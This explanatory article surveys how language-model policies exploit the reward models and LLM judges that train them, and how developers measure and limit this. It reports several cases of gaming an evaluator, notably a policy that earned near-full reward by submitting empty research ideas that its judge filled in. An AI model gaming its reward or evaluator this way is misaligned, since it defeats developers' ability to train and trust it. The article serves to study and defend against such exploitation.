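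Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. A critic might judge 99% of benchmark answers correctly but always approve wrong answers written in a certain style. A policy that can solve 40% of its problems would then get an average reward of about 0.4 by trying to solve them and 1 by adopting the style. The benchmark may contain so few of these answers that they barely affect the critic's accuracy score.

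Training the policy also changes which answers the critic sees. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a policy towards answers that the evaluator's training data barely covers. On those answers, superficial features that used to accompany quality can dominate the score. An evaluator may also give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same reward, and the policy will then tend towards whichever is easier to write.

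### The curve for scalar reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its scores the gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, then trained policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell.

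Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score from reinforcement learning roughly followed

d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β). The peak therefore comes at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which the policy is back where it started. In terms of the KL divergence itself, which is d squared, it comes at about 14%. A developer who watches only the smaller model's score gets no sign that the policy has passed the peak.

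The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve a policy's gold score at a given distance, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early. The gold scores also came from a model, so the curve shows a growing gap between two reward models' scores, and human judgment might differ from both. None of these reward models wrote critiques, and their constants may not hold for reward models that do.

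### Full reward for empty answers

A generative judge can fail in a way that a scalar reward model can't. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas for questions taken from published papers. A judge built on the much larger GPT-OSS-120B compared each idea with the source paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the central method matched and 0 otherwise.

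In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs, then rose sharply and reached almost 1 by the eleventh, but the ideas had not improved. The policy had learned to submit answers that contained no idea, and the judge, which was given the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its reasoning and scored it as a match. Salimi and colleagues could not see this from the reward curve alone and discovered it by reading answers that had earned the full reward.

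They then changed the judge and tested it on 177 expert-labeled ideas, including some from runs in which the policy had exploited earlier judges. Here, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of real matches that it approved.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| One model call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
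| Two analysts who debate, then an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Salimi and colleagues chose the judge in the last row, although it is less accurate overall than a single call and misses 70% of the good ideas. Missing good ideas slows the policy's training, but approving bad ones can reinforce them. Human experts later rated the policy's best ideas higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness, and slightly lower for feasibility.

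The perfect precision is less certain than it looks. The figures in the table imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were real matches, so the final judge approved only 16 or 17 ideas in each test. Even with no errors in 16 approvals, the true share of false approvals could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also tried more than 50 prompting strategies on the same examples, which makes it more likely that the chosen judge suits those examples by chance. The test can also only include exploits that somebody has already noticed.

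### What a noisy judge can still teach

Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell whether a policy is learning or exploiting its judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one in *Soft-SVeRL* because they trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on instructions that a program can check, such as to write exactly three bullet points. They used the program for evaluation and language models for the rewards. A DeepSeek model turned each request into a checklist, a judge decided whether the answer satisfied each item, and the reward was the share of satisfied items.

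These judges made many mistakes. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B approved 86% of satisfied requirements and 29% of unsatisfied ones, the same rates as in the example of random errors above. The policies still improved considerably. The table gives their scores, in percent, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, where the untrained policy scored 73.9.

| Frozen source of the reward | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
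|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself | 73.8 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Exact rules | 87.2 | 88.9 |

With both GPT-OSS judges, the true score was higher at 500 steps than at 200, so the policy hadn't yet lost its gains to over-optimization. The score could still have peaked between those two measurements, and it might decline with longer training. The checklists may also have helped, because a narrow question about bullet points is less likely to get a misleading answer than a request to rate overall quality.

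The first row shows a benefit of freezing the judge. With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, the policy neither improved nor got worse. When the policy and the judge shared weights that changed during training, without safeguards, the score fell to 55.1 by step 400, which is consistent with a judge that learned to approve almost everything.

### A judge that inspects the computer

The GPT-OSS judges had no special training as critics for these experiments. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with imitation and then reinforcement learning, froze it, and used it to reward another model. This other model, the policy, is an agent that operates a computer through its screen, for instance to add speaker notes to every slide of a presentation. Screenshots may not show whether the agent succeeded, so the judge can send another model, the probe, to inspect the applications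 afterwards. The judge has to decide what the probe should check and when the evidence is sufficient.

A well-chosen check can save a lot of work. In one task, a single slide without notes is enough to prove that the agent failed, but a prompted GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. In another task, the agent had to disable a presentation setting. The trained judge named both the setting and its menu, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When given only the setting's name, the probe searched for nine steps without finding it.

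The judge first imitated about 1,270 assessments by the larger model Kimi-K2.6, all with verdicts that matched the result of a program that checks the task. Reinforcement then used these rewards:

| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No usable verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge has probability p of being right from the screenshots alone, its average reward for a direct verdict is 1.7p − 0.7. If a probe would make it right 90% of the time, its average reward for probing is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The judge should therefore use the probe whenever p is below about 76%.

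GRPO would need several assessments of the same finished attempt, but probing can change the computer's state, and repeating the agent's actions may not restore it. The researchers therefore made one assessment per attempt and compared its reward with the average over a batch of different attempts. The rewards treat false approvals and false rejections alike, although a heavier penalty for false approvals would have had an effect under this method, whereas standard GRPO cancels it.

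The judge's agreement with the checking program on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 73.7% before training to 79.4% after imitation and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues then froze the judge and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent on 206 single-application tasks. They trained otherwise identical agents with rewards from the untrained version of the judge and from ZeroGUI, an earlier method that uses only screenshots. The table converts the paper's percentages into the number of tasks each agent solved at least once in four attempts.

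| Source of the reward | 206 training tasks | 74 new tasks with several applications | All 280 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| Judge before training | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| Judge after both stages | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The results fall in the order one would hope for, but the trained judge's advantage over the untrained one is only four tasks out of 280, which could easily be chance. Wang, Lu and colleagues didn't use the judge as a reward after imitation alone, so the comparison can't show how much imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed. They also didn't train an agent on the checking program's own results, which would have shown how much the judge's errors hurt the agent's performance.

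While the agents trained, the trained judge agreed with the program on 81.4% of attempts and the untrained judge on 77.8%. The trained judge's lead shrank from 4.2 points in the first half of the agents' training to 3.2 in the second. Training the judge also lowered its rate of false rejections from 10.0% to 4.6%.

They don't report false approvals, which matter more for exploitation, but the other figures can be used to calculate a minimum. The trained judge disagreed with the program on 18.6% of attempts. False rejections account for at most 4.6 of these percentage points and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so the judge approved a failed attempt in at least 13.6% of all cases. If 40% of attempts succeeded, about 30% of the rewards would have gone to failures. The agent improved anyway, which suggests that the false approvals didn't yet follow a pattern that was easy to exploit. For the untrained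 judge, the same calculation gives a minimum of 10.3%. Training may therefore have made the judge reject fewer successes without making it approve fewer failures.

The judge also asked for a probe in only 4.3% of its assessments during the agent's training. This keeps the computation needed for the reward low, but if an agent learned to produce convincing screenshots, the judge would rarely check more closely.

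### Checks around the judge

Developers can also limit what a policy gains from fooling the judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a large language model that learned partly from a judge called a pairwise generative reward model. For requests without a checkable answer, the judge compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and gives a confidence score. The training program converts this score into a win rate, the estimated probability that the answer is better than the reference.

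A win rate can't exceed 1, so extreme scores bring little extra reward. With the logistic function normally used for this conversion, raising a score from 2 to 4 increases the win rate from 88% to 98%, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than two points. This weakens the incentive to search for answers with extremely high scores. But a policy that nearly always beats the reference also has little left to learn from the comparison, whether its answers are good or merely persuasive.

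The team added penalties for specific ways of exploiting the reward. The judge lowers its confidence when an answer is too long, and answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receive no reward. As with the multiplied rewards in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, polish elsewhere in the answer can't make up for a detected fault.

StepFun trained the judge by fine-tuning an existing model on judging prompts, then using reinforcement learning on preference pairs. A second verifier reduced the judge's reward when it preferred the right answer for flawed reasons. StepFun calls this verifier MetaRM, a name RM-NLHF also uses for its critique-scoring model. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning on an internal model, the version with MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark. Sound reasons may also make a judge harder to fool, because a judge that relies on a superficial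 cue will fail as soon as the policy learns to produce that cue. Benchmark gains don't test this directly; a direct test would require counting the bad answers that earn high rewards late in the policy's training.

### A critic that keeps learning

Instead of protecting a frozen critic, developers can keep training it as the policy changes. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, 2025) does this with one model that both writes answers and compares them against written criteria. The critic first learns to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, it continues to train on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable results, such as mathematics. The team hopes this also keeps the critic's judgments of open-ended answers accurate.

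The updates address drift because the critic keeps training on the current policy's outputs. They also bring in information from outside the model, which protects against the collapse that can happen when a model's only reward is its own approval. But this protection is strongest on tasks where a program can check the answers, which are also the tasks where a critic is least needed. Checking answers to mathematics problems can reveal that a critic approves wrong solutions written in a confident tone, but a preference for flattering advice is harder to detect because no program can check the advice.

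The Kimi Team used some of its written criteria to cover this gap by prohibiting opening compliments to the user and statements about how good the answer is, both of which could raise a score without improving the answer. The team acknowledges that its criteria may still favour confident answers when a question is ambiguous. Wang, Tian and colleagues raise a more general objection to updating the evaluator. If the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, they may settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. Updates from checkable problems make this less likely, but only for blind spots that those problems reveal.

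### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, where it picks the better answer from a fixed set. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark *RewardBench 2* and found that its scores predicted results well when the reward model only had to select the best of several answers from a policy that did not change. The scores were less reliable for PPO, where an accurate reward model could still produce a disappointing policy if the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

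This difference makes sense because training can exploit the reward model's errors more than selection can. If one answer in 10,000 triggers an error, selection among 16 samples can exploit it for only 0.16% of requests. A long training run will probably sample many such answers and make them more common, as happened with the repetitive critiques in RM-NLHF.

The instruction-following experiments offer mixed evidence on the same point. Judges that were better at following instructions trained better policies, which supports using a general measure of ability. However, GPT-OSS-20B trained a policy that was 1.6 points worse than GPT-OSS-120B's after 200 steps, even though it was marginally more accurate at judging both satisfied requirements (87.3% against 86.0%) and unsatisfied ones (71.7% against 71.2%). When Dash and colleagues replaced the generated checklists with the true requirements,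 the smaller judge's policy was still 0.7 points worse. These gaps are small enough to be chance. Another possible explanation is that the accuracy figures describe answers from the untrained policy, and the larger judge may have been better at judging later answers.

Benchmark accuracy is useful for ruling out poor judges but not for choosing between good ones. Knowing which errors each judge makes helps with that choice. The least exploitable judge of research ideas was less accurate than the one it replaced, because its designers cared most about avoiding false approvals.

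### Whether a second stage makes exploitation harder

Reinforcement learning can make a judge more resistant only to mistakes that occur in its training. An exploit that appears after thousands of steps of policy training may be absent from the answers the judge learned from.

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained their judge on attempts by four fixed agents, including the same Qwen model that the judge later rewarded. The training data therefore covered that agent's initial behavior. But none of the four had been trained against the judge, so the data didn't include attempts that such training might produce. The judge's training probably also included the tasks used to evaluate the agent, since its reinforcement stage used 280 OSWorld tasks, the same number as in the agent's evaluation. The judge might agree with the checking program less often when rewarding attempts at unfamiliar tasks.

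A more direct way to prepare a judge for attempts to exploit it would be to train a policy against it, collect the answers with the highest rewards, have people or a program label them, and train the judge on its mistakes. This would add examples that ordinary preference data lacks, but each round needs new labels, and a later policy may find a different weakness.

The *VeriCUA* results also suggest a way to test whether two-stage training makes a judge more robust or only more accurate on average. On OSWorld, the trained judge agreed with the checking program 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 with no special training agreed 81.9% of the time. Each judge could be used to reward one of two identical agents over a long training run. Because the judges are almost equally accurate, average accuracy would not explain a difference between the agents. A lower rate of false approvals from the trained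 judge late in training would be evidence that it is harder to exploit.
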